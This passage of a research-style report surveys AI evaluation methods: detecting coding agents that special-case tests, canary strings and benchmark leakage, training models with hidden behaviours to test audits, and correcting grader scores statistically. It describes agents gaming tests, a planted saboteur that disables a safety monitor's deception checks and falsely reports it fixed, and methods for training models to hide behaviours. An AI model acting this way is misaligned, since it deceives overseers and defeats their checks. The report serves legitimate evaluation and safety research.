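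The wording of the instructions mattered here too. Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 one-off tasks. When Ghosh added the sentence "This session is recorded.", it cheated on 6 of the same tasks. When he instead told it not to special-case tests, it cheated on one.

Ghosh then compared two ways of detecting the cheating, an LLM grader and a set of fixed rules. The rules were applied to a record that the agent could not edit, which included its commands, file changes and network traffic. The test set had 202 honest passes and 55 cheats. Of the cheats, 46 came from the runs in the table and 9 from runs whose instructions mentioned an AI reviewer.

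| Method | Cheats caught | Honest passes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM grader with the full record | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| LLM grader with only the agent's final report | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Fixed rules over the record | 27 of 55 | 5 of 202 |

The rules could detect a value copied from a test into the solution. They missed special cases that didn't contain a copied value, such as code that returns 0 when every input is zero. Ghosh predicted before the study that the record would expose cheats the grader missed, but he reports that it did not.

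The grader's perfect score probably overstates how well it would do elsewhere. Ghosh asked each agent for a final report, and all 55 reports admitted the special case, so a grader could detect it from the report alone. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats. The grader was also Sonnet 5.5, the model that produced 47 of the 55 cheats. A special case is also easier to find in a single function than in a large project, as the lower detection rates on SWE-bench in 2025 suggest.

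Three of the grader's five false alarms came from a faulty original task, whose visible test contradicted its description. The agents had adapted their code to fit the test, and the grader flagged them for this. The answer key listed these runs as honest because the task was supposed to be possible.

### Breaking a rule and lying about it

In a pilot with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, Ghosh found that cheating is different from lying about it. The agent had to repair code whose tests contradicted each other, then submit "done" or "not done" with a short report. In 12 of the 36 runs, the instructions didn't forbid editing the tests, and in 9 of those 12 the agent edited the contradictory test and submitted "done".

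A label based only on the agent's actions counted all nine as false claims of success. But the agent disclosed the edit in all nine reports, in some cases describing it as a correction of a typo in the test. An evaluator relying on the label would have wrongly reported a lying rate of 75% for these runs.

When the instructions prohibited editing the tests and asked the agent to say if they could not all pass, it reported the problem in all 12 runs. It didn't hide a failure in any of the 36 runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 8%. Counting lies requires comparing what the agent reported with what it did. In the pilot, a Claude model made that comparison, so the count of zero depends partly on that model's judgment.

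### Impossible tasks can be broken

Zhong and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, alter the tests. For each SWE-bench task, they then ran the altered tests on the original fix and on an empty fix, and removed the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't do the same for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

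This check resembles the certification gates for checkers, but both of its candidates are supposed to fail, so it can't distinguish a test that contradicts the specification from a test file that doesn't run.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, later found many such files. They dropped 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks (16%) and 66 of 348 conflicting ones (19%) because the alteration had broken the test file. Some didn't compile, some crashed when loaded, and some lacked a file that the original task adds. They also dropped one of the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks in each version.

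A broken test file usually makes a model look more honest, because even code written to fit the altered test fails. If GPT-5 passed none of the broken conflicting tasks in 2025, its cheating rate on the working ones was about 67% rather than 54%. The 67% figure is an upper estimate, because an agent that could edit the tests might have repaired a broken file and passed.

Evaluators can catch this fault by adding a candidate that should pass. For the one-off task above, that would be a function that returns 5 for 2 and doubles every other number. If this function passes and the correct one fails, the altered test works as intended. For a conflicting task, it is simpler to run the correct solution and confirm that only the added assertion fails.

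With the broken tasks removed, the benchmark did detect a deliberately induced increase in cheating. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on coding tasks that reward cheating, and its cheating rate on the LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%.

### Measuring what a model has memorised

A string planted in training data is called a canary, after the birds that miners once used to detect gas. It should be random, so that a model is very unlikely to produce it without having seen it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, which appeared in its final form in 2019, introduced canaries as a test of whether language models memorise private text. They also defined a measure called exposure:

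exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the inserted string)

In one experiment, researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to the training data of a small model. After training, they ranked all one billion possible nine-digit sequences by the probability the model assigned to the sentence with each one. The planted number came first. Its exposure, which is log₂ of the number of possible sequences minus log₂ of its rank, was therefore about 30 bits, the highest possible value.

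| Rank among a billion numbers | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 |

Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model's probabilities would need to find the number. If the model had never been trained on the number, the number's rank would be random, so its exposure would be below 1 about half the time.

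Exposure can reveal memorisation that the model's ordinary output doesn't. The model gave the planted number about 15 times the probability of the next most likely number, which differed from it by one digit. But the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, and the planted number starts with 2, so someone who let the model complete the sentence might have concluded that it had memorised nothing.

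Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, a Google product that suggests how to finish sentences in emails. They planted canaries between 1 and 10,000 times in a training run of about a billion sequences. Even after 10,000 appearances, a canary's exposure was only about 10, which ranks it in the top thousandth of possible phrases but far from first.

The formula is still in use. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), by Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI, uses the formula to study how much the result depends on the design of the canary. In one experiment, the researchers trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by topic, and planted examples whose answers contained a four-digit code. The highest possible exposure for such a code is 13.3.

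| How the code appeared in training | Times it appeared | Median exposure |
|---|---|---|
| In the question and the answer | 64 | below 1.2 |
| Only in the answer | 16 | 13.3 |
| Only in the answer, with every canary appearing equally often | 4 | 3.4 |
| Only in the answer, mixed with canaries that appeared more or less often | 4 | 13.3 |

The model learned to copy the code when it appeared in the question, without memorising it. If the code was missing from the question, the model could produce it only by associating it with the customer's name and the rest of the text. A bank that planted only codes that appeared in the question could therefore find no sign of memorisation and release a model that had memorised real account numbers missing from the questions.

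Timing also mattered, but its effect depended on the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model. With a constant rate, codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.7 if they came early in training and 13.3 if they came late. When the rate fell during training, the order reversed, with 8.8 for early codes and 1.3 for late ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that low risk in one canary test is not sufficient evidence of low risk in another.

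### Marker strings in benchmarks

Benchmark authors use canaries for a different purpose, to help developers keep test files out of training data. The files of BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, contain a long random identifier that developers can search for. Other benchmarks have copied the idea, often including the BIG-bench string in their own files.

A model that can reproduce the string may have been trained on documents the string was meant to exclude. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, GPT-4, Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have all reproduced it. The post also says that Google doesn't use canary strings to filter its data. Another post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, infers from the string that Google probably trained Gemini 3 on a broad set of benchmark data.

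The evidence doesn't fully support this inference. A model that knows the string must have trained on some text containing it, but the string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation. A developer could remove every benchmark question and still leave those posts in the training data.

If a model can't produce the string, that doesn't prove its training data was clean either. The model may have seen the string too few times to memorise it, or the benchmark's questions may have reached the training data through a copy without the string. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), a survey, notes that the method relies on developers knowing about the strings and acting on them. The method can't stop a developer who wants to train on the test.

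### Finding leaked tests without a marker

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for the test questions themselves in what models write. The researchers gave four base models, which have not yet been trained to hold conversations, a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. If the model wrote out another question from the same test and its correct answer, word for word, they counted that question as leaked.

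| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

On HumanEval, the ERNIE model wrote out the test's problems in order and reproduced a misspelling, "examble", which served as an accidental marker string. The WinoGrande figures are probably false positives, because its questions come in nearly identical pairs and a model can produce one by changing a few words of the other. All four models did this at similar rates.

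When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last among the four models. This correction is harsh, because ERNIE might have answered some of those questions correctly without having seen them. Its true ability probably lies between the two scores.

The word-for-word rule makes false alarms rare but misses many leaks. ERNIE's leak rate was 96.3% on HumanEval but only 6.1% on HumanEval+, which uses the same problems. This is probably because HumanEval+ has its own reference solutions, and the rule requires both the problem and the solution to match. An evaluator who had checked only HumanEval+ would have missed most of the leak.

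Evaluators can test for memorization by changing a task so that a remembered answer becomes wrong. This is useful for finished agents, which usually won't continue the text of test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit in which Schaeffer and Räuker did this with Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench. In 23% of its attempts, the agent stated requirements that appear only in the hidden tests. When the auditors edited a task to contradict one of those requirements, the agent kept following the old one.

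Researchers can plant leaks of known size to find out how large a leak a detection method can find. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports on models trained with a known number of copies of a mathematics test in their training data. Even one copy measurably reduced the model's error in predicting the test's text. If a detection method finds no leak in a model like that, then finding none in another model is weak evidence that there was none.

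## Training models with known hidden behaviours to test audits

Before releasing a model, some developers run an alignment audit, which is an open-ended search for unwanted behaviour. An audit that finds nothing can be evidence of safety. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged it very unlikely, though not impossible, that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that lead to a later catastrophe. They cited the company's audits as evidence that its models were unlikely to sabotage it.

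Finding nothing is informative only if the audit would have found something that was there. Let *p* be the chance, before the audit, that a model has some hidden behaviour. Let *d* be the share of such models that the audit catches, and assume it never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If *p* is 10% and the audit catches 90% of such models, the remaining chance is 1.1%. If the audit catches only 20%, it gives the developer almost no information, because the remaining chance is still 8.2%.

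Nobody can measure *d* on ordinary models, because nobody knows which of them have hidden behaviours. Researchers therefore train a hidden behaviour into a model and test whether auditors can find it. Many papers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

### How to plant a behaviour

1. Choose a behaviour and write down what counts as an instance of it.
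2. Train it into a copy of an ordinary model.
3. Confirm that the copy shows the behaviour more often than the untrained model does.
4. Check that the training had no other noticeable effects.
5. Hide the behaviour, by keeping the description from the auditors and training the model not to admit to it.
6. Let the auditors investigate, and score their answers against the description.

The comparison with the model before this training is necessary because ordinary chatbots already show many of the planted behaviours. Most of them flatter people, so a flattering reply doesn't show that the training worked. Side effects matter because an auditor may notice that a model is odd without finding the planted behaviour, or may spend the whole audit on the wrong oddity. It also helps to include some otherwise identical models with nothing planted, to measure the false-alarm rate.

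### A blind audit by four teams

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers in imitation of human ratings. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted in Claude 3.5 Haiku the aim of getting high scores from reward models, even where those scores are mistaken. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of those errors.

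The other five tested whether the model had learned a general aim or just 47 habits. It began to exploit those five as well, although no training had rewarded this. It also exploited new errors described in a news article in its prompt. To check whether the model simply followed any preference it read about, the researchers compared this with articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. The effect was stronger for articles about reward models. These results are good evidence of a general aim, by which the researchers mean a pattern of behaviour that holds in settings absent from training, but they don't show whether the model deceives anyone.

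The model sometimes admitted its aim when questioned, so the researchers trained it not to. They also made sure that the auditors had a chance of succeeding by checking that the model could list all 52 errors when asked directly about the fictional Oxford study that had catalogued them.

Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to attribute the model's odd behaviour to the errors of reward models and identify more than 90% of the errors. The people who had trained the model graded the reports. The hours in the table are the time a team took to discover that the model knew about the errors.

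| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model's weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | The same, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | More than 70 | No |

A sparse autoencoder separates a network's internal activity into features that people can try to label. The fourth team identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the cause.

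Three of the four teams found the planted behaviour, but this is not a detection rate, because only one model was planted and the first two teams were originally a single team. The organisers split that team after one member solved the problem in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake. All three successful teams succeeded by finding the invented documents, which made up 1 in 10,000 of the texts in one of the collections they received. Such documents are unlikely to exist for a behaviour that nobody planted.

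The planting also left an accidental clue. The third team noticed the invented name "Carlos Mendoza" in one training example, searched for it, and found one of the documents. The researchers think the name appeared in both because their language models tend to reuse certain names. The clue probably didn't change the result, because the team had already got the model to mention reward models and an Oxford study, and was about to find the documents from those better leads.

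Because the answers were known, the researchers could also compare a complicated tool with a simple one. The fastest team had used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were active while the model read a sentence about AI models with concerning behaviours. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the work, reports that searching the training data for texts similar to that sentence worked equally well. But when the starting point was a recipe for an omelette with chocolate in it, the search returned only more recipes, while the sparse autoencoder still found features related to errors in reward models.

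### Automated auditors

A team of people can audit a model with an implanted behaviour only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can restart a language-model agent as often as they like and measure how often it succeeds. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, built three such agents and tested each on models with implanted behaviours.

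The first agent attempted the same problem as the four teams and solved it in 13% of runs. It tended to settle on an early guess. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had used this problem while developing the agent, so both figures may overstate how well it would do on a new one.

The second agent writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher describes. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything worrying. Bricken and colleagues report that it found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, which is consistent with a true rate between about 40% and 89%. This agent produces many suspicious transcripts, which a person has to read to find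 the real problems.

The third agent also found behaviour that nobody had planted. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other for long enough, they very often drift into expressions of spiritual bliss. This shows that the agent can find unplanned behaviour, but not how much it misses. The same applies to Petri, a similar open-source auditing tool. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduced the tool, reports that tests on 14 leading models found deception and attempts to undermine oversight. Nobody had a complete list of those models' hidden behaviours, so the results couldn't show what Petri had overlooked.

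### Finding saboteurs before release

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 test of a shortened version of Anthropic's own pre-release audit, which uses an internal version of Petri. The researchers started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about the company's internal work, and trained three copies to sabotage that work. To make the training examples, they had a model respond to requests under secret instructions to sabotage Anthropic, then deleted the instructions and the model's private reasoning. The test also included two harmless models, the starting model and one with extra training on documents about how Claude should behave.

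The saboteurs are called overt because the researchers didn't train them to hide what they were doing. In one of the audit's simulated tasks, an engineer asks a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that keeps crashing. The saboteur edits the monitor so that it no longer checks for signs of deception or self-preservation, then reports that the problem is fixed.

Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, which random guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

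Petri's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always described the sabotage correctly, but this evidence was lost when the software combined results from thousands of transcripts. If 10 of 2,000 transcripts show flagrant sabotage and score 10 out of 10, while the rest average 3, the overall average is only 3.035. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

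All five models behaved erratically, which made the averages harder to interpret. Treutlein and colleagues note that every saboteur would have stood out if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5. But the harmless models also scored significantly worse than the released version, so an auditor who compared each model only with that version might have suspected all five of sabotage.

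The test supports only the narrow conclusion that this audit, with a person reading transcripts, can catch a model that sometimes sabotages openly. The researchers expect a model to be much harder to catch if its sabotage looks like honest mistakes, or if it behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

### AuditBench

Five models are too few to measure how detection varies. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, all from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to anyone who claims to be a researcher at Anthropic.

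The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on transcripts of 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that testers had observed the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4, then told these models that they were PRISM-4.

Sheshadri and colleagues also used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour. In the milder one, the models learned from conversations in which another language model had rewritten every admission. In the stricter one, they also learned from the original admissions, labelled as examples to avoid. Each behaviour could be planted through either transcripts or documents, so combining these with the two hiding methods gave four versions of it. They report that without the training to hide it, models admitted to the behaviour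 in about 9% of test prompts if they had learned from transcripts and 51% if they had learned from documents. The stricter method reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

The researchers checked that each model had learned its behaviour by running it through 50 scenarios designed to bring that behaviour out. A language model scored the responses, and all 56 models showed their behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

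While searching for side effects, the researchers found a serious fault in which a model's reply also included the user's next message. It appeared in about a fifth of the 11,060 audit transcripts they scanned, nearly all from models with the stricter hiding. The fault arose because about 11% of the examples in those models' training data mistakenly had a user's message in place of the model's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. In the worst model, the share of test responses flagged for the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms.

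The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. It submitted up to ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model in each set-up, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
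|---|---|---|
| None | Chat only | 35.5% |
| Batches of text to continue | A helper model writes many text openings, and the tested model continues them outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| Batches of user messages | The tested model writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Batches of forced openings | The tested model has to continue answers that begin with set words | 51.6% |
| Petri's transcripts | The agent reads the results of a separate Petri audit | 30.9% |
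| Steering towards honesty | A change to the network's activity while it answers | 22.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the helper model. Agents that had to write their own text openings, user messages or forced openings did no better than with chat alone, and they never used text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

Petri scored low overall, but its effect varied by behaviour. With Petri, the agent recognised models that agree with users even when the users are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it recognised models that care strongly about animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts, compared with 60 without them. Petri's standard instructions mostly set up chances for serious sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviours resemble. Bloom, a related tool that writes tests for a described behaviour, has had less checking.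 According to Sheshadri and colleagues, its developers validated it on a small set of models with implanted behaviours.

### Detection depends on how the behaviour got there

The best tool's 58.0% is an average of very different results. Among models trained on documents, it found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs with the milder form of hiding and 82.6% with the stricter form. Its average on models trained on transcripts must have been about 31% to bring the overall figure down to 58.0%. The same tool would have scored about 71% on a benchmark with three document-trained models for every transcript-trained one.

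The tool probably worked because it recovered traces of the training material, which pointed to the hidden behaviour. A model that has read 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may write something similar when it has to continue a piece of text. Similarly, when the model that gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback had to write a user's message, it often invented a user from Anthropic, because its training had included many such users. This led the agent to the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions whose behaviour was less well hidden.

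Behaviour that arises unplanned may leave no such traces. A model might learn to flatter people from thousands of slightly generous ratings, without any explicit reference to flattery. The agent did worst on models that had learned from transcripts and had the stricter hiding, averaging 22.2% across all the tools. On these models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. If a developer starts with an estimated 10% chance of hidden behaviour, an audit that finds nothing lowers the estimate to 1.5% if the detection rate is 86.6%, but only to 8.0% if it is 22.2%. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the true one for unplanned behaviour, which could be lower than both.

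Sheshadri and colleagues respond by recommending that researchers test any tool on models trained in many different ways and remain uncertain about which of them most resemble future systems. This protects against recommending a tool too widely. Interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal activity, raised the average success rate on document-trained models with the milder hiding but lowered it on models with the stricter hiding, which someone who had built only the first kind would have missed.

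Still, in all four versions, someone chose a single behaviour and trained it in directly over a short period, which the researchers acknowledge may make it easier to find. Adding more methods would widen the range of results, but the models still wouldn't be a sample of natural cases. The researchers also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder hiding, and included those 12 in the published averages. This may partly explain why the interpretability tools did better on the models with milder hiding.

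The success rates also can't be used directly as *d* in the formula. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour and could make ten guesses. In a real audit, someone would have to work out which of the ten guesses was right, or whether any was. The benchmark gives no false-alarm rate either, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. Anthropic's saboteur test did include harmless models, and so did a 2025 game about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025*, the game's five models were a mix of sandbaggers and decoys with distracting but harmless behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues note that conversation alone was not enough to identify the sandbaggers.

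### A language model confirms both the behaviour and the guess

AuditBench uses one language model grader to decide whether a model learned its planted behaviour and another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to decide whether the auditing agent identified it. Other Claude models wrote the training conversations and documents, and the agent also runs on a Claude model. If these models share a loose idea of what "subtle self-promotion" means, the first grader could credit a model with a behaviour that people wouldn't recognise, and the second could credit the agent for finding it.

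The comparison with the original Llama is a partial safeguard. A grader that found self-promotion everywhere would also find it in the original model, so the gap between the two models would be small. But the agent's guesses have no similar safeguard. A lenient grader would raise every tool's success rate, especially for tools that produce vague guesses.

The saboteur test has the same problem, and its grader was more closely related to the audited models. The researchers had made the saboteurs from the same model that confirmed the sabotage, and that model was also one of the two harmless models in the audit. However, Bowman also read examples of open sabotage by all three saboteurs, which strengthens the evidence. Marks and colleagues also used a Claude model to measure how often their model exploited each error, but people graded the teams' reports against a written list.

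An independent check of whether a behaviour took hold doesn't always need people. Several of AuditBench's behaviours leave evidence that an ordinary program or a library catalogue could settle:

| Planted behaviour | Check that avoids a language model |
|---|---|
| Invents sources on AI safety | Look up each source |
| Writes code that works only on the given tests | Run the code on other inputs |
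| Hides coded messages in data it generates | Decode the data and search for the messages |
| Promotes itself subtly | Have people compare its answers with the original model's, without knowing which is which |

For the last kind, the readers should see both models' answers to the same prompts, shuffled together. If they report self-promotion equally often in both models' answers, the training failed, regardless of the grader's result.

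People could also check the agent's guesses without being told which behaviour the model was trained to have. A reader would get the ten guesses from one run and the list of 14 behaviours, and mark every behaviour that a guess clearly describes. A specific guess should match one behaviour, while a vague guess such as "the model is biased" might seem to match several and should get no credit. A few hundred runs, chosen at random from successes and failures, would be enough to estimate how often the grader counts a failure as a success, and how often it does the reverse.

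Researchers could also check for lucky guesses by running the agent on the original Llama, telling the agent that the model has a hidden behaviour, and having the grader compare its guesses with each of the 14 descriptions. Any match would be due to luck, a lenient grader or a behaviour that Llama already had. If the flattery description matched in 30% of those runs, a 35% success rate on the flattering models would be only weak evidence that the agent had detected the trained behaviour.

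### Networks with a known mechanism

Some interpretability tools are meant to explain how a network produces its output. A known behaviour isn't enough to test them, because researchers can train a model to flatter people without learning which parts of the network produce the flattery. Two earlier projects built small networks whose mechanisms are known.

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles short programs into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. A researcher might write a program that counts how often the letter *x* has appeared so far. Because Tracr calculates the weights from the program instead of training the network, the researcher knows what each part does. If an interpretability tool attributes the counting to a part that plays no role in it, the researcher can tell that the tool is wrong.

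Networks made this way look very different from trained ones, and a tool that works on them may fail on a real model. InterpBench, which Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces the difference by training small networks to follow a chosen program. During training, the activity of one part of the network is copied from a run on one input into a run on another, and the network is trained so that its output changes as the program predicts. The parts that aren't meant to carry out the program are trained to have no effect on the output. The resulting weights are more realistic, but the program describes the network accurately only to the extent that the training succeeded.

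AuditBench tests interpretability tools on a much larger network, but it scores only whether the agent names the right behaviour, so a useful tool can look useless. On a model that writes code to fit the given tests, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a good clue. The agent didn't follow it up, asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead, and missed the behaviour. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a network with a known mechanism and comparing the tool's output directly with that mechanism.

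## Correcting automated scores with a small labelled set

Once an evaluator has measured a grader's sensitivity and specificity on cases with known answers, she can correct the grader's score on outputs that nobody has labelled. Suppose a company's support assistant sometimes reveals one customer's details to another. A grader reads 10,000 conversations and flags 300 (3%). Some flags are false alarms, and the grader has probably missed some leaks, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 3%.

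### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let *t* be the true share of conversations with a leak and *f* the share that the grader flags. The two-by-two table then looks like this:

| | Leak | No leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | *t* × sensitivity | (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity) | *f* |
| Grader passes | *t* × (1 − sensitivity) | (1 − *t*) × specificity | 1 − *f* |
| Total | *t* | 1 − *t* | 1 |

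The top row adds up to *f*. Solving it for *t* gives the correction:

*t* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The invented grader from earlier flagged 4% of answers, with a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 97.8%. From these figures, the formula gives 10%, the true share of wrong answers.

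The denominator, called Youden's *J*, is the share of real leaks that the grader flags minus the share of clean conversations that it flags. A perfect grader has a *J* of 1. A grader that flags both kinds equally often has a *J* of 0, so its flags contain no information and the formula is undefined. When *J* is just above 0, the formula magnifies every error in *f*. The grader in the airline and shop study had a sensitivity of 8% and a specificity of 99%, so its *J* was 0.07, and a one-point error in *f* would become a 14-point error in the corrected rate.

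### A rare misbehaviour

Suppose the grader of the support conversations has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The corrected leak rate is then 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%, which is about 128 leaks in the 10,000 conversations. The grader caught about 103 of them. Its other flags, about 197, are false alarms, so only about a third of its flags are correct.

This estimate depends heavily on the specificity:

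| Specificity | Estimated true rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5% | 68% |
| 98.5% | 1.9% | 51% |
| 98% | 1.3% | 34% |
| 97.5% | 0.6% | 17% |
| 97% | 0% | 0% |

At 97% specificity, false alarms alone would account for all 300 flags. Below 97%, the formula gives a negative rate, which usually means the specificity estimate is too low or chance has affected one of the samples. Sensitivity matters much less here. Raising it from 70% to 90% only lowers the estimated rate from 1.5% to 1.1%.

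The evaluator therefore needs a precise figure for specificity. The number of clean cases required for a 95% margin of error *e* is about:

3.84 × specificity × (1 − specificity) / *e*²

Estimating a specificity of 98% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 clean cases. A margin of one point takes about 750, but the data would be consistent with any true rate from 0% to 2.5%.

The labels also have to be accurate. If reviewers overlook leaks in 1% of the conversations they label as clean, adding more labels will not establish the specificity to within half a percentage point.

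### An interval that counts both samples

A corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons. The 10,000 conversations are a sample of what the assistant does, and the labelled cases are a sample of how the grader errs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval that includes both. If *n* is the number of graded outputs, *m*₀ the number of labelled clean cases and *m*₁ the number of labelled leaks, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

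[ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + *t*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁ ] / *J*²

The first term is the uncertainty from the graded outputs, and the other two are the uncertainty from the labelled set. The published interval also includes minor adjustments that help when samples are small, such as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each labelled group.

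The table shows the 95% interval for the support assistant if the evaluator has labelled 100 real leaks.

| Labelled clean cases | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0% to 3.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.5% to 2.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.8% to 1.8% |

An ordinary interval calculated from the 300 flags alone would run from 2.7% to 3.3%, which looks far more precise than any of these but doesn't contain the corrected rate. The paper reports the same problem in simulations of a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 graded outputs and 200 labels. The ordinary interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where the grader's false positives and false negatives cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

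Evaluators can choose how to divide their labels between the two kinds of case. The paper suggests first labelling at least ten of each, then dividing the rest by a rule based on the error rates found. For the support assistant, this rule, which assumes a nearly perfect grader, gives about 10 clean cases per leak. Minimising the variance directly gives about 27, but with 3,100 labels either split gives a margin of about 0.8 points, compared with 1.0 for an equal split.

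Finding 100 real leaks is difficult, however. At a true rate of 1.3%, reviewers would have to read about 7,800 randomly chosen conversations.

### Prediction-powered inference

In prediction-powered inference (PPI), the evaluator corrects the score by taking the grader's average over all the outputs and adding its average error on a random labelled sample. The error is the human label minus the grader's verdict. This method doesn't require estimating sensitivity or specificity.

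Suppose a grader marks 82% of 10,000 answers correct. People label another 200 answers, chosen at random from the same source, and the grader scores those too. It passes 30 answers that people marked wrong and fails 10 that they marked right. The average correction is (10 − 30) / 200, or −10 percentage points, so the corrected score is 72%.

A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much weight to give the grader:

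labelled average + λ × (grader's average on all outputs − grader's average on the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the estimate from the human labels alone. PPI++ uses the value that minimizes the variance of the estimate, which is about 0.55 in this example. People marked 70% of the labelled answers correct. The grader marked 80% of those same answers correct and 82% of the unlabelled ones, so the estimate is 70 + 0.55 × (82 − 80), or 71.1%.

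| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 82.0% | 0.8 points, but the estimate is biased |
| 200 human labels alone | 70.0% | 6.4 points |
| PPI | 72.0% | 6.1 points |
| PPI++ | 71.1% | 5.6 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 74.7% | 10.7 points |

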